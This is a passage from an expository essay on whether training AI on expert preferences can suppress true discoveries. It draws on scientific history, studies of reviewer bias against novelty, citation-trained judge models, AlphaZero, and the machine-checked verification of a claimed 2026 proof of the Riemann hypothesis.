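always equals +2 or −2, because either B₁ and B₂ are equal and the second bracket is zero, or they are opposite and the first bracket is zero. The average over many pairs must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. The limit of 2 assumes that the setting of one detector doesn't affect the result at the other, and that the choice of settings is independent of the ready-made answers.

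In 1972 Clauser and Stuart Freedman measured correlations too strong for ready-made answers to explain. Clauser had hoped to find the opposite. In 1982 a French team led by Alain Aspect changed the settings while the light was travelling to the detectors. In 2015 a team in Delft obtained an average of about 2.4 with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, in an experiment that closed the main remaining loopholes. Physicists still disagree about what entanglement implies about the world, but hardly any now doubt the measurements.

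Einstein had asked whether quantum mechanics was complete. A model trained on physicists' verdicts in 1950 would have learned to give the theory's correct predictions, but it might also have learned to dismiss his question as philosophy. Bell's theorem came from taking that question seriously. Judges can therefore hold back a discovery even when they prefer the correct theory.

### Startling claims that were false

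Experts' intuition made them too willing to believe in N-rays, a new kind of radiation that the respected French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. X-rays and radioactivity were recent discoveries, so more new rays seemed believable, and dozens of scientists reported seeing the effects of N-rays. They detected the rays by judging whether a faint light had become slightly brighter. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a supposedly essential prism in the dark. Blondlot kept reporting the same results.

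People believed in polywater for longer. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water condensed in very thin glass or quartz tubes became syrupy, froze at a much lower temperature and boiled at a much higher one. Laboratories around the world published hundreds of papers about it. Chemists then found the samples were full of impurities. Denis Rousseau, an American sceptic, showed that the infrared spectrum of polywater looked much like that of human sweat.

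In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists working in Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water. Physicists objected that ordinary fusion of this kind releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to kill anyone nearby. Other laboratories tried the experiment, and most found no unexplained heat. By the end of the year, a panel advising the US Department of Energy had judged the evidence unconvincing. An expert who dismissed cold fusion on the first day because it contradicted nuclear physics would have been right and saved months of work.

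### Accurate judges who miss most discoveries

Experts might be right to reject most startling ideas and still seriously hinder discovery. In an invented example, scientists make 10,000 startling proposals, of which 100 are true, and experts reject 95% of the false proposals and 80% of the true ones. About 99% of the rejections are correct, but the experts have rejected 80 of the 100 true proposals.

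| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| Rejected | 80 | 9,405 | 9,485 |

The judges are right about 9,425 proposals, or 94%. Yet they miss four of every five discoveries, and only about 4% of what they accept is true. A judge who rejected everything would be right 99% of the time but miss every discovery, so accuracy is a poor way to choose judges for this job.

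The judges are still worth consulting when tests are expensive. A laboratory that can run 515 tests will make 20 discoveries if it tests the proposals the judges accept, but only about five if it picks proposals at random. About one in 119 of the rejected proposals is true, so testing all of them makes sense only if a discovery is worth more than the cost of about 119 tests.

Famous vindications like those of Copernicus and Wegener are a very unrepresentative sample of rejected ideas, so their number doesn't tell us how often experts reject true ones. Suppose historians remember all 80 of the true proposals that experts rejected, but only one in 200 of the 9,405 false ones, or about 47. Then 80 of the 127 remembered proposals, or 63%, will have been true, although the real proportion among all rejected proposals is under 1%. Memory can also mislead in the other direction, because true theories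 that scientists rejected and nobody revived aren't in the history books. We remember Wegener because other people eventually returned to the idea of continental drift.

The three vindicated cases therefore show that excellent judges can reject a true theory for decades, sometimes for good reasons, but not that a startling claim is likely to be true or that an AI system should distrust experts. A model trained on those judges' verdicts would learn their mistakes along with their much more numerous correct rejections, and the judges' overall accuracy would not reveal the mistakes.

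### Preferences for theories and preferences for methods

One possible response is to train AI systems on human preferences about how to test a theory, and let the evidence decide whether the theory is right. This would be a good solution if scientists had always agreed on how to judge theories, even as they changed their minds about which theories to accept.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that when a new framework replaces an old one, scientists' ideas about which problems matter and what counts as a solution change too. He described the long periods between these changes as "normal science", in which researchers extend a shared framework until it runs into problems they can't solve. In a later essay, Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists look for in any period: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.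 But these don't settle every choice, because scientists can disagree about which matter most. Copernicus's system explained the planets' backward motion more simply than Ptolemy's, but it was inconsistent with the physics of the day and no more accurate until Kepler improved it.

The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a firmer standard: scientists should judge a whole research programme over time. A programme is progressing if some of its predictions of new facts come true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what others have found. By this standard, the magnetic stripes counted strongly in favour of moving continents, while the land bridges were a poor adjustment. The same standard might not have favoured Wegener in 1930. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so scientists can use his test to judge which side is ahead, but not to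 predict which will win.

The evidence from geology supports Kuhn on specific methods. American geologists preferred modest theories built up from observations, and this preference about method helped lead them to reject continental drift, a true theory. Oreskes observes that they attacked drift for features that geologists later admired in plate tectonics, such as its attempt to explain so much at once. She thinks geologists had to loosen or abandon several older commitments before they could reopen the debate. Training a model on preferences about method from 1925 would have preserved those commitments.

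People's preferences about particular tests were more reliable than their preferences about theories. Tycho and Rothmann agreed that a star's parallax would show that the Earth moves, and disagreed only about why nobody had seen it. Clauser accepted a result he had hoped not to get. Wood could test for N-rays by removing the prism, whether or not he found them plausible. In each case, people could recognise a good test before they knew the result. Learning to prefer such tests would give a model a way to correct its teachers, which learning their favourite style of theory would not. The tests can still contain hidden mistakes, as Tycho's measurements of the stars did.

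### Scientists could argue back

The analogy is weakest in comparing the scientific community to a panel of raters. Tycho and Rothmann argued by letter and knew each other's evidence. Astronomers who disagreed with Tycho could build better instruments, and Kepler used Tycho's own observations to improve the theory that Tycho had rejected. A rater usually gives one verdict on a pair of answers, and the model can't reply or run an experiment to change the rater's mind. Preference training could therefore make a mistaken consensus last longer than it would among scientists.

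Minority views also survive better in a scientific community than in a single AI model. Graney mentions that historians can identify perhaps fifteen followers of Copernicus in Tycho's time, and those few were enough to keep the idea alive. RLHF can almost eliminate a minority answer from a model, which affects everyone who uses it. *The Denario project* (2025) warns that AI research agents built on similar data and designs could lead to "perpetual normal science". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems that learn a mistaken consensus from the scientific literature. It proposes building them with different training data, methods and starting assumptions, so that they don't all discard the same ideas.

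But more argument wouldn't always have helped. In a debate before an impartial judge in 1600, Tycho would probably have beaten Rothmann, because nobody yet had a good answer to the problem of the giant stars. New observations eventually provided one. Silver and Sutton say that progress beyond each old way of thinking required interaction with the world. Scientists did settle these disputes that way, but Copernicus developed his theory mostly from older observations, and Bell arrived at his theorem by reasoning alone. A system without a laboratory might therefore propose a revolutionary theory, if its training hadn't taught it to discard the idea.

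Researchers may soon be able to test the analogy directly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English text from before 1931, a period that covers the early debate over continental drift. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Engineers could test the effect of preferences by asking judges with only the knowledge of 1930 to compare answers about Wegener, training the model on their verdicts, and checking whether it could still make the case for drift. The model's existing preference training used a modern judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Levine and colleagues hope to use their historical models as judges in future.

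Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably work. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that models trained only on old text were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model predicted descriptions of events from different periods about equally well. But Levine and colleagues admit that their model contains some information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. In an experiment on continental drift, even a few modern footnotes in reprinted geology books could give away the answer.

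## How well experts judge new ideas before the results are in

Measuring how often experts misjudge new ideas requires more than famous cases like Wegener's. Researchers need a complete batch of ideas, including the forgotten ones, and a record of how each one turned out. Nobody has a list of which ideas were true, so most studies use later citations as a stand-in, even though some wrong papers are cited often.

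### Grant proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real competition for research grants at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly gave each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score on a ten-point scale. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals.

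The team measured novelty from keywords rather than from anyone's opinion. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million medical articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six are new, its novelty is about 9%.

Among proposals with similar topics, formats and authors, the most novel scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. Reviewers apparently liked some novelty but disliked proposals that departed far from existing research.

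The size of the penalty is uncertain. The estimate is based on the 689 scores for which the team had details about the authors. Without adjusting for topic, format and author, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't observe which proposals were good. They accept that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

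Another of their results is firmer because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant. The team thinks this is because specialists notice more faults. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the proposals would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. A reward model trained on specialists' scores could therefore learn quite different preferences from one trained on scores from scientists in neighbouring fields. Adding more reviewers wouldn't correct a dislike of novelty that they all share.

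### Late recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations over 15 years to 661,643 papers published in 2001. They measured novelty by looking at the journals each paper cited. If no earlier paper since 1980 had cited two of those journals together, the pair was new, and it counted for more if the journals had little in common:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

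The similarity is close to 1 if papers tend to cite both journals alongside the same other journals, and close to 0 if they don't.

They illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, and each linked a materials science journal to a journal in biology or a related field. This gave the paper a score of 5.79, among the top 1% in its field. The method has since helped researchers trying to map the brain's wiring, but the paper wasn't among the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

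Of the papers from 2001, 89% contained no new pairs. Compared with these, the most novel 1% in each field had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% after 15 years, which raises a 1% chance to only about 1.6%. Highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least-cited 10%.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited when only the first year or two of citations were counted, but more likely from the fourth year on. Most of their success came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being among the most cited nearly doubled. Within their own field, they had no clear advantage even after 15 years.

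Scientists' early response to novel work is therefore a biased guide even to their own later response. This doesn't show that the novel papers were more often true, because a paper can also be cited often for a useful method or by people refuting a striking error. The measure may also make novel papers look slightly more successful than they are, because it counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years.

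### Papers that leading journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published, including 62 that the three journals accepted. Articles that reviewers had rated more highly generally received more citations. Among the rejected manuscripts, those that editors had turned down without review received fewer citations than those they had sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited articles, 12 of them without review.

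Missing all 14 is weaker evidence against the editors than it sounds, because journals that accept so few papers will miss most of any group. If they had chosen 62 of the 808 articles by lottery, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that the editors did worse than chance, only that their skill at sorting ordinary papers gave them no visible advantage with the 14 most influential ones. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable, since excellent laboratory research may not suit a clinical journal's readers.

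Citation counts may also overstate how well journals judge papers, because a paper gets more readers in a famous journal than it would elsewhere. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* largely avoids this problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the same journal, so rejection helps predict a paper's later influence. Neither study repeated the research in the papers, so neither shows whether the journals favoured true findings.

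Siler and colleagues suggest that selection methods that raise the average quality of published science may also increase the risk of rejecting outstanding or unconventional work. Preference training could carry a similar risk. A reward model trained on these editors' decisions would probably improve the average paper a model writes, but the decisions contain little information about which papers will be exceptional.

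### Rating ideas before and after the experiment

Two experiments led by Chenglei Si at Stanford come closer to directly testing how well experts judge new ideas. Experts rated research ideas before anyone had tried them, and other experts rated the results. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them more accurate or less biased.

The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared 49 ideas from researchers with 49 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model long out of date. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the source from the writing. On average, the 79 reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. However, most of the researchers had thought of their ideas on the spot, and on average they placed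 them only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

Reviewers' overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, and were almost unrelated to how feasible they thought it was. The penalty for novelty in grant proposals may not contradict this, because Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty from keywords, while these reviewers reported how new an idea felt to them. A prompting method can feel new and still be close to existing work, and the grant reviewers also rewarded small amounts of novelty.

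The reviewers disagreed too often to be reliable judges of which ideas were good. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, one group's scores correctly predicted whether the other would place an idea near the top or the bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers at two major AI conferences, who could see experimental results, agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time.

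In the second experiment, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea assigned at random from their preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. They could change details such as the data set, but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

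Average scores out of 10, before and after researchers carried out the ideas:

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones by 1.2 points. Afterwards, they rated the AI ideas 0.7 points worse. With only 43 projects, the human lead at the end could be due to chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain why scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Training a system with a reward model based on the first set of scores would have led it to propose more ideas like the AI ones, even though their advantage disappeared when researchers tried them.

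Part of the explanation is that many reviewers scored how good an idea would be if it worked, without accounting for the chance that it wouldn't. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict," then explained that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once reviewers could see the results, they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and other weaknesses that they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

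The changes that researchers made to the ideas explain little of the fall in scores. In six AI ideas, they replaced human evaluators with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. The fall in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Reviewers who were disappointed with the results may have marked everything down. The second set of scores were also human opinions, although better-informed ones.

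For most qualities, an idea's score before the experiment was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, higher excitement scores before the experiment went with somewhat lower ones afterwards. Si and colleagues warn that ideas about prompting may not be typical of research, and a newer model might propose better ideas. But the weak relationship is a finding about the human reviewers, and a newer model wouldn't make them better at predicting results.

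### Predicting the result itself

Asking experts to predict an experiment's result tests their knowledge more fairly than asking whether they like the idea, because the question has a right answer. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues did this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took summaries of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with different but plausible results. The 171 neuroscientists who took part picked the real version 63% of the time. Language models averaged 81%, with each model's choice taken to be the version whose text it predicted better.

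*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) set a similar test for AI research, asking experts and models which of two methods would score higher on a set of benchmarks. On a small sample of pairs, experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on the outcomes of past experiments, and that could search for related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. This system was right 77% of the time on the full test set and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. Without this training, even strong models of the time did no better than chance.

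In both studies, models learned to predict results without copying experts' opinions about the ideas they were tested on. This supports the view that a system's beliefs should come from evidence. But the models learned patterns from earlier research, and most published results fit those patterns. A model that judges a result by how well it fits those patterns would presumably have predicted the outcome of Clauser's experiment on entangled particles poorly if the literature it learned from had pointed to the opposite result.

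### Training a model on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach a model to predict which papers would be influential. Scientific taste usually means the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in. They define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure a paper's potential impact by its citations:

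potential impact = sum over all future years of (expected new citations in that year)

The researchers began with 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv, published up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the one with more citations as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 30 and 20 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 doesn't. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

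They then trained language models to act as the judge. For each pair, the model read the titles, summaries and publication dates, reasoned about them in writing, and chose a paper. It did this eight times, earning 1 point whenever it chose the more cited paper. Training strengthened or weakened each attempt according to

(points earned − average of the eight attempts) / standard deviation of the eight attempts

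If six out of eight attempts were correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. The reward is verifiable because a program can check the answer against the citation counts. But the program checks a prediction of how other scientists behaved, not whether a paper's claims are true.

The team tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training, scored 81.6%. That 11-pair difference could easily be luck, but it is impressive that such a small model matched it.

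The judge was also 83.1% accurate on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. On biology papers from another site, its accuracy was only 70.6%, less than six points higher than before training. The judge was compared only with other language models, so the results don't show how well experienced scientists would have done. But scientists may not set a high standard. When editors at the *BMJ* forecast how many citations individual manuscripts would get, their forecasts showed only slight to fair agreement with the actual numbers.

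The judge had an advantage over Si's first reviewers, because a published paper's summary usually reports its results. The judge's accuracy therefore shows that it can predict which finished papers will attract citations, which is easier than predicting which untested ideas will succeed.

### How the proposed ideas were tested

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a second model to propose ideas. This model reads the title and summary of a highly cited paper and writes titles and summaries for eight possible follow-ups. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

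To evaluate the trained model, the team asked three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) which of two ideas would receive more citations, and took the majority vote. The larger trained model's ideas beat its untrained version's ideas 81.5% of the time. They beat the three evaluators' own ideas 54.2% of the time on average, but lost to Gemini 3 Pro's ideas more often than they won.

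Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the evaluation may not reflect their real potential, as the team acknowledges. The evaluators had correctly chosen the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time, which the researchers offer as a reason to trust them, but those papers hadn't come from a model trained to win such comparisons. A summary written as if for a finished paper can also describe results that nobody has obtained. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the reliability of AI judges varies greatly between tasks, and that AI reviewers pay too little attention to novelty compared with experts.

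The team also trained the same model using an ordinary language model as the judge, one that had not been trained on citations. The resulting model's ideas still beat the untrained version's 73.0% of the time. So most of the improvement came from learning to write what language models already preferred, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 points. Si's experiments suggest that even a large lead in ratings may mean little once somebody tries the ideas.

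### Are citations a measurement or a preference?

Citations arguably count as a grounded reward by Silver and Sutton's standard. They come after publication, as a result of what a paper contributed, and some are from scientists who have used its methods or built on its findings. A scientist's decision to spend a year developing someone else's idea is much better evidence of its value than a reviewer's opinion after half an hour of reading a proposal.

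But citations record what scientists chose to work on, and scientists can choose a subject because it is fashionable or because a famous colleague started it. A judge trained on citations from the years of excitement about polywater would probably have learned to rate it as promising. Citations are therefore best understood as a slower and better-informed kind of preference. They measure a paper's influence and are only indirect evidence that it is right.

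Tong and colleagues largely accept that they are learning a preference, and defend doing so. They appeal to Hume, who took the joint verdict of "true judges" as the standard of taste, and argue that citations reveal a similar verdict, reached through long interaction among researchers. Hume, though, didn't extend his standard to science.

The team also tried to rule out the simplest kinds of favouritism. Training still improved the judge's accuracy when they compared papers linked to the same academic, from the same subfield and the same three months, and when they matched papers closely by topic. The judge has therefore learned more than which authors and broad subjects are popular. But there are also fashions within a topic, such as a technique that everyone adopts, and these tests can't remove their effect. Training on citations also raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from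 78.1% to 86.3% at predicting which papers attract attention online. The team presents this as evidence that what the judge learned carries over to other measures, but a judge that had learned only what is popular would improve too.

The greatest difficulty is that the test counts citations too early. They define impact as total citations over all future years, but for the papers from 2025 they used counts from July 2026, at most about a year and a half after publication. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited this early. A judge could therefore score well by preferring work that scientists are ready to use immediately, and a model trained on that judge's preferences would learn to propose more such work. If many researchers then followed the model's suggestions and cited one another, the citations would make the judge seem right.

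The team recognises that some important papers are slow to attract citations, and suggests modelling how citations build up over time. Training only on papers at least 15 years old would be simpler, but in 2026 a judge trained this way could learn only from work published by 2011, before most of the methods AI researchers now use existed.

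## Results that can be checked but are not yet understood

A game of Go is over in hours and its score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves, whereas citations take years to accumulate and depend on what other scientists choose to work on. Games are therefore a good way to study what happens when a system becomes better than the experts who might have judged it.

### Moves that experts thought were mistakes

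In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Strong players had learned to avoid such moves early in the game because they let the opponent take secure territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his colleague Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, was puzzled at first but soon decided it was beautiful. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1.

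AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. It estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search also drew on what it had learned from games against itself.

A single win is weak evidence about a single move, since players often win despite a mistake. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which other professionals called divine. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Later analysis with stronger programs showed that the move would have failed against a correct reply. So some experts had overrated Lee's move, while others had been too harsh on a different one.

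AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It knew only the rules and began by playing at random. In each position, a neural network gives every legal move a probability p and predicts the result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search then looks ahead and produces better probabilities, π. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

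(z − v)² − sum over legal moves of π × log p

where z is the actual result. (The full formula has another small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.) If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second part teaches the network to suggest moves that the search found to be good. Human approval plays no part in either.

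In 2017 DeepMind compared a self-taught, Go-only forerunner of AlphaZero with the same kind of network trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, the self-taught program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

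People don't necessarily learn anything from a program that wins. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They recorded the network's internal activity as a long list of numbers, both along the line of play AlphaZero chose and along a line it rejected. They then looked for simple weighted sums of those numbers that were consistently higher for the chosen lines, and treated each sum as a candidate concept.

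Most candidate concepts were useless, so the team kept only those that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated it, chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. It was novel if it was harder to build from patterns in human games than from patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles, although nobody had named the concepts or explained them in words. The team scored an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person. But four players solving a few dozen puzzles each is too small a sample to measure the size of the effect, and there was no comparison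 group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

The evidence from Go covers far more players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from a 71-year period, using a modern Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. Move quality had changed little for decades before AlphaGo, then rose. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Some of the gain may come from memorised openings. An earlier study by Shin's group found that players improved most once free programs let them explore the AI's reasoning, including its expected continuations and winning chances, instead of only its finished games.

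So people could learn from a system that no longer needed their judgement. They could test an idea in a game the same evening, which helped. Mathematics now has a checker as objective as the score in Go, but mathematicians have had much less time to learn from its most famous result.

### A proof in 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about a function called zeta. For any number s whose real part is greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

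ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros matter because they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for the primes below x is never off by more than √x × ln x / (8π), provided x is at least 2,657. For a million, this limit is about 550.

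On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

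The proof's outline is easier to follow than its length suggests. Bartosz Naskręcki's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood deductions. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over primes and their powers. On arbitrarily distant stretches of the number line, the sum never exceeds its expected value by much more than √x. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sum above that bound, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, so none lie on the other side either.

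Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. It uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, so the chain has about a thousand lifts when x is a million. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft explanation written with AI models, derives the hypothesis from the estimate but reduces the estimate to thirteen statements that it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which is much shorter, also leaves out the key arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can therefore read why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but they don't yet have a complete explanation of why the estimate holds.

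### Four checks in one day

The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks answer four questions Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier for anyone presented with AI-written Lean code.

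Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. A proof can be flawless but prove the wrong statement. For example, if someone replaced "equal to 1/2" with "between 0 and 1", Lean would accept a proof of something mathematicians have known since 1896. Alpöge's theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had examined.

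The second check is that the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. This rules out missing files and proofs that work only on their author's computer. Sutherland (2026) compiled all 175,187 files at MIT (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and dozens of other people reported doing the same.

But code can compile and still prove a different theorem from the one intended. For example, a file could define "zeta" as a function that always equals 1. That function has no zeros, so the theorem would be trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A file could also assume the hypothesis as an extra axiom, so Sutherland listed every axiom behind the theorem and found only the three that Lean normally uses.

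The last check was for errors in Lean itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland had used to compile the Riemann proof. So the volunteers exported the proof as plain data, which cannot run hidden code, and gave it to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. One of them, con-leche, accepted all of the proof's declarations, about 1.5 million, in just over three minutes.

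Several checkers, like several judges, are much better than one only if they don't share a fault. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) recall a false disproof of another famous conjecture, about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. It passed both Lean and an independent checker because both had the same flaw. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including con-leche, offer some protection against this because they come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Referees who read a human proof make the same assumption, and they can also miss errors when they are tired.

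These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### What people still had to judge

None of the programs could confirm that Mathlib's definition matches what Riemann meant. In words, the definition is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition that s is not 1 keeps this made-up value from affecting the statement. A reader has to know this to see that the condition is harmless.

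People can also test a definition by using it to prove known theorems. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) develop the theory of these functions in Mathlib and use it to prove a classical theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. If the definitions were wrong, familiar theorems like this would probably have been impossible to prove. The statement of the hypothesis is also short, and people had settled on it before there was any proof to defend.

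Newer or vaguer problems are harder to state. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which shapes the formula should cover. Euler couldn't have used a proof checker in 1750 to find out which definition he wanted. DeMillo and Lipton worry that AI systems may now write definitions as well as proofs, and that mathematicians will spend their time checking whether a system understood the question.

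Their concern applies more to OpenAI's October 2026 release than to Alpöge's proof. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and 162 of them had machine-checked proofs. Few of those problems are likely to have had a formal statement examined as thoroughly as Riemann's.

### When the written proof is a different proof

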